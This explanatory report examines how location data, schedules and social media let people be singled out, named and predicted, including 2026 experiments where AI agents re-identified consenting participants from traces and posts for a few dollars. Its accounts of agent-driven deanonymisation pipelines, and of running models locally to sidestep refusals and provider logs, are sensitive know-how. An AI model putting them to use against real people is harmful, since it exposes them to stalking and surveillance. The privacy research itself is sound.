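# Using location and social-media data to single out and find individuals

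## What location, schedule and social-media data reveal

Location data are records of where a device, a vehicle or a person was at a given time. Phone networks need them to route calls, weather apps use them to pick the right forecast, and advertisers use them to choose which shop to promote. People can also use them to find someone. In February 2020 the journalist Byron Tau reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that US immigration officers had bought access to data from ordinary phone apps to track immigrants. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, identifies this as the first confirmation that American agencies bought such data for surveillance. Citizen Lab uses the term "ad-based surveillance" for watching people through data that apps and digital advertising first collected.

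A location record ties a device or person to a place and a time. A single record is seldom useful, but a series of records for one device or person, called a location trace, will usually reveal a home, a workplace and some habits within a few weeks. Analysts use a trace to work out a person's regular places, times and companions, which they call a pattern of life. Venntel, an American data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data, usually without dealing with the people it describes), used the phrase in its marketing, telling potential customers that 90 days of tracking one device had yielded the user's "bed down location, work location" and visits to government buildings. The quotation comes from *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator.

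### Where the records come from

Outdoors, satellite positioning is the most exact of the common sources. A receiver in the phone computes its position from the time radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. For *A comparative analysis of positioning errors in 4G and 5G smartphones*, Zhong, Wray and colleagues (2026) sent 27 research assistants around a Canadian university campus, each carrying a 4G phone, a 5G phone and a dedicated satellite receiver in a pocket or backpack, and compared the recorded points with known ones. In open space the median error was 3.2 metres for the 4G phones and 2.0 metres for the 5G phones. Underground it rose to 10.5 and 5.5 metres. The dedicated receiver, which relied only on satellites, gave no usable data indoors. Most errors were small, but a few were very large. The 5G phones ran on a private campus network, so ordinary users may get somewhat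 less accurate positions.

Constant satellite positioning drains a battery, so phones rely heavily on Wi-Fi to find their location. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) describes the method. Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts an identifier. Phones that already know their position periodically send Apple or Google the identifiers they detect, along with their coordinates, and the companies use these reports to map access points. Another phone can then submit the identifiers around it. Google's system calculates and returns the phone's position, while Apple's returns the positions of the access points and leaves the phone to calculate its own. Phones can use Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that shops and stations install in fixed spots, in the same way over shorter distances. A list of nearby networks is therefore effectively a location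 record. Android treats it as such and, since version 8, has required apps that scan for Wi-Fi to hold a location permission, according to *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025).

A phone company can tell which cell tower a phone is using, whatever apps are installed, but this only narrows the phone's location to a sector. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on police access to phone location, cites sectors of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles (roughly 0.3 to 10 square kilometres). It contrasts them with Google's Location History, which combined satellite, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cell-tower and internet-address signals. At the time of the case, Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres about every two minutes and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. An internet address alone is much less precise, and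 brokers who have nothing better use it to infer a city.

Cars and cameras provide location data that is linked to something other than a phone. A connected car, which has its own satellite receiver and mobile data link, can send its manufacturer positions about as exact as a phone's, but they track the vehicle, whoever is driving. A number-plate camera stores each plate it reads with the time and the camera's position, which places the vehicle on a particular stretch of road. The vehicle isn't recorded between cameras, so how much of a journey is captured depends on how close together the cameras are. An ordinary traffic camera stores only pictures, which can't be linked to a particular vehicle or individual until a person or a program recognises a vehicle or a face in them.

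### From an app to a buyer

Most of the commercial trade in location data begins when someone lets an app use their location. On an Android phone, the "precise" permission lets a free weather app locate the user to within about 50 metres, and sometimes within 3, according to an August 2026 report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. The "approximate" permission gives an area of about 3 square kilometres, which is enough for a forecast.

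An app probably includes some code that its maker did not write. A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code from another company that app makers include to show adverts, count users or earn money, and it can collect data. Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so every SDK in an app receives whatever access the user grants the app. When an SDK collects location data, it sends the record to the company that made it, which sells the record or passes it to a broker. The record typically holds coordinates, a time, some details of the phone and an advertising ID, which is a number that the phone's operating system gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device. EFF reported in 2022 that X-Mode, a broker with its own SDK, paid app makers three US cents a month for each American user.

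The Norwegian journalist Martin Gundersen traced his own records down this route in 2020. He installed an app called Funny Weather and two navigation apps, gave them his location, and then used European data-protection law to find out which companies held his data. Funny Weather had sold it to a broker called Predicio, which had sold it to Gravy Analytics in Virginia. From there it reached Gravy's subsidiary Venntel, which sells to American government agencies. The navigation apps' data also reached Venntel, partly through another broker.

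The other route needs no deal between the app's maker and a broker. When the weather app has advertising space to fill, it can sell it through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that takes less than a second. An advertising SDK in the app sends out a bid request containing the advertising ID, the time, the name of the app and often a location, sometimes with the user's age, gender and supposed interests. The auction system passes the request to dozens or hundreds of companies so that each can decide what the space is worth to it. All of them receive the data, even though only the winner shows its advert. In *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the FTC alleged that the broker kept data it received this way, even from auctions it did not win.

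The precision of the location depends on who runs the auction. Google's *Geographical Targeting*, an undated page for bidders, states that Google works out the location in its bid requests only from internet addresses, not GPS, and limits coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, about a kilometre from north to south. Other companies collect much more precise locations. EFF recorded the traffic of two Android apps, a QR-code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million, and found both sending precise coordinates to the advertising company BidMachine. BidMachine's documentation had stated that it did not collect precise location. After EFF asked about this, the company corrected the documentation but kept collecting precise location by default.

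SDKs give buyers richer data, such as the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, while the auctions cover more people. Citizen Lab cites one company that claimed to reach 40 million phones through an SDK in 400 apps, and a broker of auction data that claimed to reach more than a billion devices.

Two principles of data-protection law are relevant to this trade. Purpose limitation means that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. One of Gravy's suppliers showed people a screen with the words "Let's get you some cash", which asked them to share their location so that they could be shown nearby offers. The screen did not mention brokers or sales to government. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept its location data indefinitely.

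### Why an advertising ID is not anonymous

Data tied to an advertising ID is pseudonymised: codes replace names, but each person's records stay linked. The advertising industry has long called these IDs anonymous, but linking the data back to a named person, known as re-identification, is often quite easy. A location trace can be enough by itself, since few people share both a home and a workplace, and researchers have measured how few records are needed. Companies also re-identify people by matching lists. Gravy Analytics advertised that a business comparing its own customer data with Gravy's database would recognise 60% of its customers. The FTC found that some brokers sell advertising IDs already linked to names, postal addresses and phone numbers.

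*How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a 2026 report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes how reporters at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* identified people in a data broker's free sample. The sample contained two weeks of data on about a million devices, and the people they identified included a colleague.

A phone's owner can reset the advertising ID, but this often fails to break the trace. Girish and colleagues examined 52 SDKs that scan for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. They ran apps on a modified phone and fed it artificial wireless signals to see what the SDKs collected and sent. About a fifth of the SDKs linked resettable identifiers, such as the advertising ID, to permanent ones, which would let a company join the old trace to the new.

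Commercial location data can be inaccurate or incomplete. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that bought data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning. The US tax authority stopped using Venntel's database after failing to find its suspects there. Citizen Lab argues that for targeted surveillance, it does not matter if 90% of the data is flawed, as long as the target's device is in the set. That is right about finding a device, but the flawed records could still harm the people they describe.

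### What schedules and social media add

Social media supply the faces and plans that a location trace lacks. A profile has a name and a portrait, and tagged photographs and comments show who spends time with whom. A landmark in the background can show where a picture was taken, even if the picture has no coordinates attached. An event page gives a place and time in advance, and a work rota or class timetable does the same for every week. Commercial software gathers much of this automatically. Tangles, a product of the surveillance company Cobwebs Technologies and now of its successor Penlink, collects posts, relationships and event attendance, and its image module picks out landmarks and faces, according to documents that Citizen Lab reviewed.

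Ana, an invented example, is a nurse who works nights at a city hospital and runs with a club on Sundays. Her phone's location data, stored under an advertising ID, shows a device that spends three nights a week at the hospital, most days in one apartment block and Sunday mornings by a lake. Many people would match any one of those patterns. Everyone on her ward can see her shift pattern, which shows only when she is at the hospital. The club's public page shows her first name, her face, two friends who stand beside her in most of the pictures, and next Sunday's meeting point. Probably only one device matches both her shifts and her runs, so someone who combined these sources could link the device to Ana and learn her home address, which she never published.

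At least one company has tried to sell a combination of location and social-media data. According to EFF, citing reporting from April 2022, Anomaly 6, an American seller of app location data, proposed a partnership to a firm that monitors social media. Clients would be able to learn who had sent particular tweets, where they were, and who was with them.

### Three questions to ask of the data

"Where is this person?" begins with someone already known and asks for places. Venntel sold a tool for following a single device "continuously".

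The usual way to find out who was at a place is to use a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map to select every device recorded inside it during a set time. Police use geofences when they have a crime but no suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that when police already know the suspect, there are usually better options, such as seeking only that person's records.

Some searches start with a profile and produce a list of people who fit it. Gravy Analytics offered more than 1,100 ready-made "audience segments", each a list of advertising IDs. Mobilewalla built segments of pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, and the FTC alleged that clients used its lists to try to identify people who took part in union organising, among other purposes.

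Who is exposed depends on the type of search. A search for Ana's whereabouts exposes mainly Ana and her friends. A geofence around the lake covers every runner, angler and dog-walker who was there that morning, and a profile search covers everyone in the database. In practice, one search leads to another. In a product demonstration, Anomaly 6 identified 183 devices that had been at the headquarters of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, then tracked one of them around the United States, to an airfield in Jordan and back to its user's home.

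### Three ways to be wrong

One kind of error is placing a phone in the wrong location. Of the points that Zhong and colleagues' phones recorded inside a building, 15% (on 5G) to 21% (on 4G) landed outside it on the map. Sellers can obscure this error by giving coordinates with many decimal places. Gravy's documentation called for at least five, which is about one metre, and the FTC concluded that such a signal could show which room a person was in. But a coordinate with five decimal places can still be several metres off, and typical indoor errors of three to five metres make it easy to confuse two adjoining rooms or flats. Locations based on internet addresses can be much further off. When Google knows only the city, it fills the coordinate fields with the city's centre point and gives the radius in a separate field. A buyer who ignores the radius will place the person at that point, where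 they may never have been. Scatter in the points matters less over many nights, because a home still shows up as a cluster, but a single record can't be averaged with others.

Location data can also point to the wrong person because someone else has the device. American case law relies on the observation that people "compulsively carry" their phones, so a phone's movements closely match its owner's. That is true of most people on most days, but it doesn't prove who had the phone on a particular afternoon. People lend phones, sell them, share them with a spouse and leave them in cars. Similarly, a number plate identifies a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving. The table that links an advertising ID to a name can also be out of date, so an accurate trace may be attributed to the wrong person.

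Location data can identify the right person and place but still lead to a wrong conclusion about the person. According to Gravy's material, people observed at toy stores and children's events could be labelled "Stay-at-Home Parents", which would also include the shop assistants. Ana's three nights a week at the hospital could mark her as seriously ill, and a program that treats a person's night-time location as their home would record the hospital as hers. In the *Chatrie* case, police wrote in their application for a geofence warrant that it might help identify the robber, accomplices or witnesses, but coordinates alone can't distinguish between them.

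Better receivers make a wrong place less likely. They do nothing about a borrowed phone or a mistaken inference.

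## Experiments that put names to location traces

Researchers have known since at least 2013 that a few places and times are usually enough to single out one location trace in a very large collection, even with names removed. Finding the right name for a trace was much harder for a long time, because a person had to do the searching. In 2026, several teams gave that work to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search, and the cost of finding a name fell to a few dollars.

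### How few points single out a trace

Each known place and time for a person rules out the traces that don't match it. Suppose a collection holds 1.5 million traces, any one point matches one trace in a hundred, and the points are independent. One point leaves about 15,000 traces, two leave 150, and three leave one or two. After four points, the expected number of strangers who still match is 0.015, so the remaining trace almost certainly belongs to the right person. Real points are not independent, since neighbours use the same station and some share an employer, but people's weeks differ enough that combining points still narrows the traces well.

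Unicity is the usual measure of how easily location traces can single people out. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) defines it as the share of traces that are unique given a certain number of points picked at random from each. The best-known figure comes from 2013, when de Montjoye and other colleagues found that four points singled out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. Such points are easy to get from a geotagged post, an online check-in or seeing someone make a call.

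The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that these numbers come from small data sets, and estimated that only 1% of about 20 million traces would be unique on four points. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the effect of data set size using three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave only the hour and the antenna (an area of about a square kilometre), yet four points still singled out 98% of people. With three points, the share fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among the full million. They had no data for larger populations, so they used a statistical model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. In case the model was wrong, they also derived a lower bound of 22% (about 13 million people) with four points and 87% with five.

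El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one perfect double, which gives the lowest unicity mathematically possible. For two points, it predicts that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the real share was about 70%. This largely discredits the 1% estimate, though the 93% is still a model's output. For 20 million people and four points, unicity ranged from 43% to 100% depending on the model's inputs. Unicity also differs between real data sets. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users, and further points never raised the share much past 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015).

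A person's home and workplace are especially identifying when combined. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge calculated how many American workers share the same home and work areas. The median group has one member when both locations are known to the census block, 21 when they are known to the larger census tract, and 34,980 when they are known only to the county.

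### From a unique trace to a name

None of these figures measures how often someone could name the people whose traces were studied. Unicity applies when someone already knows a few facts about a person and wants to find that person's trace. A buyer who has only the trace must work from coordinates to an address and from the address to a name, and can fail at either step. Following European guidelines, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes uniqueness from identifiability, because a record can be unique without giving anyone the means to identify the person behind it.

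In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), John Krumm of Microsoft Research tried to find drivers' homes and names from their location traces. He lent GPS receivers to colleagues and their families, who kept them on their dashboards for at least two weeks. This gave him traces from 172 drivers whose names and addresses he knew, so he could check his results. Four simple programs guessed where each driver lived using only the traces, and the best had a median error of about 60 metres. Krumm then used an online telephone directory to find the name listed nearest to each guess. The two most successful programs each led to the correct names of nine drivers, or about 5%.

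Several things limited the attack. An error of 60 metres is enough to point to a neighbour's house, and the software that turned coordinates into street addresses was poor. It matched only 1.2% of the drivers' recorded positions to their own home address, although they surely spent far more of their time there. Even when Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, the directory gave the right name for only 33% of them. It had no entry for 43% and a different name for 11%, and the remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes. Drivers may also park some distance from their front door, so a car's location only approximates its driver's.

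So Krumm could have named only about 57 of the 172 people even with perfect coordinates, and his programs correctly named nine, roughly one in six of those. An attacker could not easily have told which nine names were right. Krumm warned that more sophisticated attacks could include estimates of uncertainty, and he expected address lookup and directories to improve because both had good uses.

### A Swiss test with AI agents

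Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, approached Krumm's problem with AI agents instead of fixed rules. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the team try to identify them, and did not check beforehand how visible each was online. To avoid handling anyone's real movements, they built artificial traces around the participants' true home and work addresses. Each trace covered three weeks and had points scattered as a phone's would be, gaps, some timestamps out of order, and invented leisure stops that made the home and workplace harder to pick out. They had examined a real broker's data set to see what such data looks like, and identified nobody in it.

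The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial AI model from Anthropic. It first estimated where the person lived and worked, then matched those estimates to addresses and assessed whether the home address pointed to one household or many. If the address was specific enough, the system looked for candidate names in public sources and for separate evidence that would confirm one. It stopped when the evidence was too weak. The agents had no access to the participants' details and used no fake profiles or other deception. The researchers have not released the code, instructions or traces.

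For scoring, the authors worked out by hand how far public information could identify each participant. They concluded that 25 could be named, two could be narrowed down only to a household, and the other 16 could not be identified.

| What public information allowed | System gave a name | System gave a household | System gave neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
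| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The system gave 19 names, of which 18 were correct. Those 18 people were 42% of the whole group and 72% of those it could have named. In the two cases where it identified only a household, the household was correct, which gave the person's surname. It missed five people altogether. For two of them, it had found the right name but rejected it, either because it could not confirm the workplace or because the home was in a building with several flats. Someone willing to accept more mistakes could relax those rules and would probably get more correct names, but also more wrong ones.

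Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes, with nobody supervising. All 43 attempts ran four at a time and finished within a day. Including the failures, each correct name cost about $5.35.

Thees and colleagues compare their agents' 72% with Krumm's 5%, which overstates the improvement because the 72% excludes people nobody could have named and the 5% includes them. Measured the same way, the share named rose from 5% to 42% of everyone, or from about 16% to 72% of those who could be named. That is still a very large improvement, and the agents could also withhold doubtful names, which Krumm's programs could not do.

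### How far the Swiss result carries

The sample was small, at 43 people. Even if it had been random, a 95% confidence interval around the 42% would run from about 28% to 57%, and the share of names that are right could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%. It was also a convenience sample, in which 33 people appeared by name on a company website and 32 had a LinkedIn profile. People with less visible jobs would presumably be harder to find. The paper presents its result as a proof of concept, not as an estimate for the population.

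The artificial traces may have made the task easier because they were centred on the true addresses, whereas points from a real phone may be noisy enough to fall on the house next door. They also followed the timetable of someone who works by day and sleeps at home, so the experiment did not test hours like Ana's. But they may have made the task harder because their leisure stops were made up. An attacker could check real stops, like Ana's Sunday runs, against event listings or membership records.

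The system depended heavily on public registers. Nineteen participants appeared in a public residential register, and the system named such people more readily than those with little presence online. It also used a Swiss federal register that records the type of building at each address and the number of dwellings in it. Many countries keep a similar register. In those that don't, an attacker would have to use less precise substitutes. Linking an address to a name also becomes much harder where residential listings are closed to the public.

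Living in a block of flats gives some protection in any country, because coordinates lead to a building but rarely to a particular flat. Twenty-two of the participants lived in buildings with more than one household. The system could give a full name for a single-family house, but for a small block it normally identified only a household unless the other evidence was unusually strong, and a large block could end the search. Knowing where someone works can undo this protection, since dozens of people may live at Ana's address but perhaps only one of them works at the hospital.

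The study included only one run of each case, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. It also included no attempt by a human investigator at the same traces, so the saving in labour is a reasonable guess.

### From pseudonymous accounts to people

Social media can supply the outside points that are assumed to be known when unicity is measured. Someone who posts under a pseudonym about a conference, a cancelled train and a local race has published several places and times. A reader who works out who runs the account can link those points to a named person.

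Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. To be able to check the results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links that would have identified them. An agent with web access then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and gave 25 wrong names, so about nine in ten of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52%, and 72% to 90% of its answers were correct.

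The authors acknowledge that these users had chosen to reveal who they were and probably wrote less guardedly than people with something to hide. They also ran the agent on interviews with 125 scientists who had not revealed themselves, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appears to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. The authors checked these matches by hand and cannot be certain of them.

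For larger tests, the team replaced open web searches with a fixed pool of candidates. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. Software first narrowed the pool to the accounts with the most similar content, then language models compared the best candidates and either chose one or gave no answer. With the threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous film ratings released by Netflix, found 0.1%. Matching worked much better for people who had written more. In another test, the team split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them. With 90% of answers right for each group, they succeeded for 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten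 or more.

In most of these tests every person had a match waiting to be found. In the world at large most people would not, and each of them is an opportunity for a false accusation. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where precision is the share of answers that are right and π is the share of people who have a match at all. T is the share of those people whom the attacker finds, M is the share for whom the attacker picks the wrong match, and F is how often the attacker gives an answer for someone who has no match.

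In the Swiss experiment, the system named 72% of the people it could have named and wrongly named one of the other 18. According to the formula, if only a tenth of the people in a data set could be named, the same rates would make about four names in ten wrong. One error is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but a tool that is reliable in a test can clearly be much less reliable on a population where most people can't be found.

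Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the attacker's chances. They calculate that their method could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it could falsely match no more than about one unmatched person in a million, and they tested only 5,000 unmatched people, too few to measure a rate that low. They also extrapolated from pools of up to 10,000 candidates to estimate that the strongest version would find about 35% of users among a million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a more general model for forecasting how accuracy changes between a small experiment and a whole population.

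### Anonymity that depends on effort

Statisticians who release data about people often rely on de facto anonymity. They accept that someone could identify a person in the data, but expect that doing so would take more effort than it is worth. European law uses a related test of whether identification is reasonably likely. The effort required has also protected most people who aren't in any data set of interest. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation."

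Their experiment, published on 1 December 2026, compared AI agents with professional investigators, which the Swiss one did not. Consenting volunteers let both try to answer intrusive questions about their families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents did as well at one-eighteenth of the cost. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the cost at $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators. These figures can't be compared directly with the Swiss ones, because this experiment began with known people and the Swiss one with nameless coordinates, but both replaced hours of skilled labour at little cost.

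Identifying people this way also requires less expertise than it used to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose AI agents and plain-language instructions. Given two slightly altered film ratings and 1,000 anonymous users to choose from, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original hand-built algorithm. An agent running Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time. With four or more ratings, all of them were right more than 90% of the time.

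AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but this is unlikely to restore the old barrier. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own. Some capable models also run outside any company's control. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked agents to identify the real people behind 822 invented interviews that drew on public information about them. The five best configurations succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases, and two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Thees and colleagues note that running a model locally would also leave no record with a provider.

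Some data sets are more exposed than others, even when searching them is cheap. d'Entremont, El Emam and colleagues treat the risk as the probability that someone attacks the data multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. Agents make an attack more likely by making attempts cheaper, but its success still depends heavily on what the data contains. The team tried to identify people in a sample of Google searches that the company had protected as the European Commission required. They built profiles of 98,501 people who had attended conferences, sports events and the like, and looked for their searches. Google confirmed matches for 0.094%, or about 93 people. Each match took three hours and cost €105, which the team considers too little to deter anyone, but they rate the risk as insignificant under their chosen threshold because so few attempts worked. A broker's location traces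 usually have no comparable protection, because the names are removed but the exact coordinates remain.

At the Swiss study's average cost, trying to name the owner of every device in the million-device sample that *L'Echo* obtained would cost about $2.2 million. A state could afford that, but the work would take eight years at four traces at a time, and running thousands of searches at once might exceed the limits that public directories place on automated visitors. But few people who want names need to try every device. Trying the 183 devices that Anomaly 6 picked out in its demonstration would cost about $410.

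## Predicting where a person will be

Most people return to a few places at regular hours, so their past locations are a good guide to where they will be. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) measured this regularity in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, using three months of phone-company records from 50,000 people. Each call placed the caller near a tower, within an area of about 3 square kilometres. People spent about 60% of their time near just two towers, usually the ones closest to home and work.

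The team then identified each person's most visited tower for each of the 168 hours in a week. On average, people were near that tower 70% of the time. The figure rose to about 90% at night and was lowest between noon and 1 pm and between 6 and 7 pm, when many people were travelling. Guessing someone's location this way requires only an old location trace. However, the team used the same three months of data to identify the towers and to measure the 70%, so guesses about later weeks would probably be somewhat less accurate.

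The method can also be used for people who don't work office hours. If Ana, the nurse from the earlier example, works the same three nights every week, her usual place at 3 am on those nights is the hospital. If her nights rotate, the hour of the week is less useful for predicting where she is, but she may still visit places in a familiar order, so a good measure of routine has to capture that order too.

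### The entropy of a trace

Song and colleagues used entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A person equally likely to be in any of 64 places has an entropy of six bits, because 2⁶ = 64. Entropy is lower if the person favours some places, and lower still if the visits follow a regular order.

People's movements typically had an entropy of about six bits per hour when it was calculated only from the number of places they visited. The entropy fell to 0.8 bits when the calculation also included how often, in what order and for how long they visited each place. That is the uncertainty of choosing between 2^0.8, or 1.74, equally likely places.

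Researchers usually estimate the entropy of a trace with a method borrowed from file compression. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, give the formula as

S = n log₂(n) / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

where n is the number of records in the trace. Λᵢ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at record i that has not appeared earlier in the trace. A person with a strict routine keeps repeating long sequences, so the Λ values are large and the entropy is low.

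A phone left a record only when someone used it, so a typical person had no recorded location for about 70% of the hours. Song and colleagues therefore estimated what the entropy would have been with complete records, after checking the method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour. They dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, which left 45,000.

### From entropy to a ceiling on accuracy

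A result from information theory called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a predictor is right with probability p. Some uncertainty remains about whether a given guess is right, which amounts to H(p) bits. When the guess is wrong, the person is in one of the other N − 1 places, which adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together these must cover all the uncertainty in the trace, so the highest possible accuracy is the value of p that solves

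S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where S is the entropy, N is the number of places, and H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

For a person with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is about 93%. When p is 0.93, H(p) is 0.366 bits and the second term, 0.07 × log₂(49), is 0.393 bits, for a total of 0.759. No predictor could achieve 95% accuracy, because that would allow only 0.57 bits of uncertainty, less than the trace contains.

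Song and colleagues found that the highest possible accuracy for predicting a person's location was close to 93% for most people, and below 80% for nobody. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten. Much of the predictability came from the order of visits. When the team used only how often people went to each place, the highest possible accuracy was typically about 30%.

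The 93% is an upper limit, and the team did not build a predictor to see how close one could get. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that researchers calculate this limit from an estimate of entropy, not its true value. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) describes a study by Lu and colleagues that put the limit at 88%, though simple predictors exceeded it on some traces. Lu and colleagues attributed this to movement patterns that changed over time. No predictor can exceed the true limit, so the estimate must have been too low for those people.

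### How much of it is staying put

The main objection to the 93% figure is that it mostly reflects people staying where they are. Someone who is at home at 2 am will almost certainly be there at 3 am, and predicting that requires no knowledge of their habits. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) point out in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* that using shorter time steps or larger areas can bring the accuracy of such guesses arbitrarily close to 100%.

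They tested this on phone data from 604 participants in a Danish study, most of them students at one university. With time steps and areas similar to those of Song and colleagues, guessing that a person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. They then kept only the changes of place, so that home, home, work, work, home became home, work, home. The highest possible accuracy for predicting the next place fell to 71.1%.

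Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, reached a similar result with 454 students from the same study. They also tried a Markov chain, a simple model that predicts the place that has most often followed the current one. For the next 15 minutes, it was almost exactly as accurate for each person as always guessing that they wouldn't move.

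| Study | What is predicted | Estimated ceiling | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Tower area, hour by hour | 93% | 70% (usual place for that hour) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Area of similar size, next hour | 95.5% | 88.3% (no move) |
| Cuttone and colleagues | 50-metre square, next 15 minutes | about 95% | about 70% (no move) |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next different place | 71.1% | 39.8% (Markov chain) |
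| Cuttone and colleagues | Next different place | 68% | about 40% (Markov chain) |

When Cuttone and colleagues tried to predict the next different place a person would visit, even their best model was right less than 45% of the time. The two lower ceilings come from the same group of students, so they are not independent evidence. Students also move between classrooms and may keep more irregular hours than other people, so the ceiling could be higher for someone with one workplace.

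Reported accuracy can also depend on how exact the prediction has to be. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study in Côte d'Ivoire in which Markov chains predicted where someone would end the day with more than 90% accuracy, but only to the level of the prefecture, an area like a county.

How much the objection matters depends on what the prediction is for. A traffic planner needs to know about journeys, so the lower limits on predictability apply. Someone who wants to find a person can wait until that person is asleep or at work, when their location is easiest to predict. Armies work out a target's pattern of life for the same reason. But an area of 3 square kilometres can contain thousands of homes, so a correct prediction at that scale would not identify a particular home.

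### What other people's data adds

People who spend time together go to the same places, so one person's records contain information about another's movements. Chen and colleagues measured how much information, using three services where people "checked in" at places they visited. On one of them, Weeplaces, a person's own history gave an average ceiling of 47%, well below 93%, probably because check-ins rarely record people staying put.

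They then calculated the ceiling without the person's own history. It was typically 17% using the records of the most informative friend. Using strangers who had checked in at the same places within the same hour, it was typically 12% with one stranger and 20% with three, which is higher than with the most informative friend. By extending the trend beyond ten people, the team estimated that friends could eventually provide 94% of the predictability in a person's own history, and strangers 85%. Strangers who visited the same places hours earlier or later were about as informative as those who visited within the same hour.

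These percentages are shares of a 47% ceiling, so even a perfect predictor using friends' data would be right only about 44% of the time. The team also selected both friends and strangers by how often they checked in at the same places as the person, which they could only know from the person's own check-ins. An outsider with no records of someone would not know which strangers to look at.

Some studies have tested predictions for people whose own locations were hidden. In *Finding Your Friends and Following Them to Where You Are*, Sadilek, Kautz and Bigham (2012) describe Flap, a system that estimates where a person is from the known positions of their friends. According to the University of Rochester, where they worked, Flap could place someone within 100 metres with 85% accuracy using only friends' locations. The people in the test were "highly active users" from two areas, as Sadilek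 and Kautz note in *Modeling the Interplay of People's Location, Interactions, and Social Ties*. Few people have friends who publish their exact positions that often, so the test conditions were unusually favourable.

With less data from friends, the predictions are much coarser. *Choosing the right home location definition method for the given dataset* (2015) reports that a 2010 study of American Facebook users placed almost 70% of those with at least 16 friends within 25 miles (40 kilometres) of home. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018), Garcia, Goel and colleagues studied what could be learned about people who had not joined Twitter. They simulated this by predicting Twitter users' locations only from friends who had joined before them. The median error was about 72 kilometres, and it was smaller for people with more friends on the service.

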